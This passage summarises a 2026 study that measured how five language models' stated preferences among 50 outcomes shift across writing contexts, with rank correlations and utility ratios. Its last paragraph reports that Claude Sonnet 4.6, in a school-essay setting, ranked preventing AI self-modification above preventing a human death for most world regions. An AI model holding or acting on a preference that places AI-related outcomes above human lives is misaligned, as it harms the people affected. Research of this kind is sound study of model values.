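*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the exchange rates. It asked five models to compare 50 outcomes, both in a bare prompt like the original and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The choice was still forced, but the models could reason first.

The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between settings. The order within some groups changed much more, especially among outcomes about human lives and animals. For the typical pair of outcomes, the largest ratio of their utilities across the five settings was 2.47 times the smallest. This somewhat overstates the effect of the setting, because noise alone would make the largest of five estimates exceed the smallest. Between two settings, the ratio changed by a factor of about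 1.55 on average. These ratios also differ from the original exchange rates, which came from curves for varying numbers of lives.

Some of the comparisons that had caused alarm changed order between settings. In the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one human death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other three settings.
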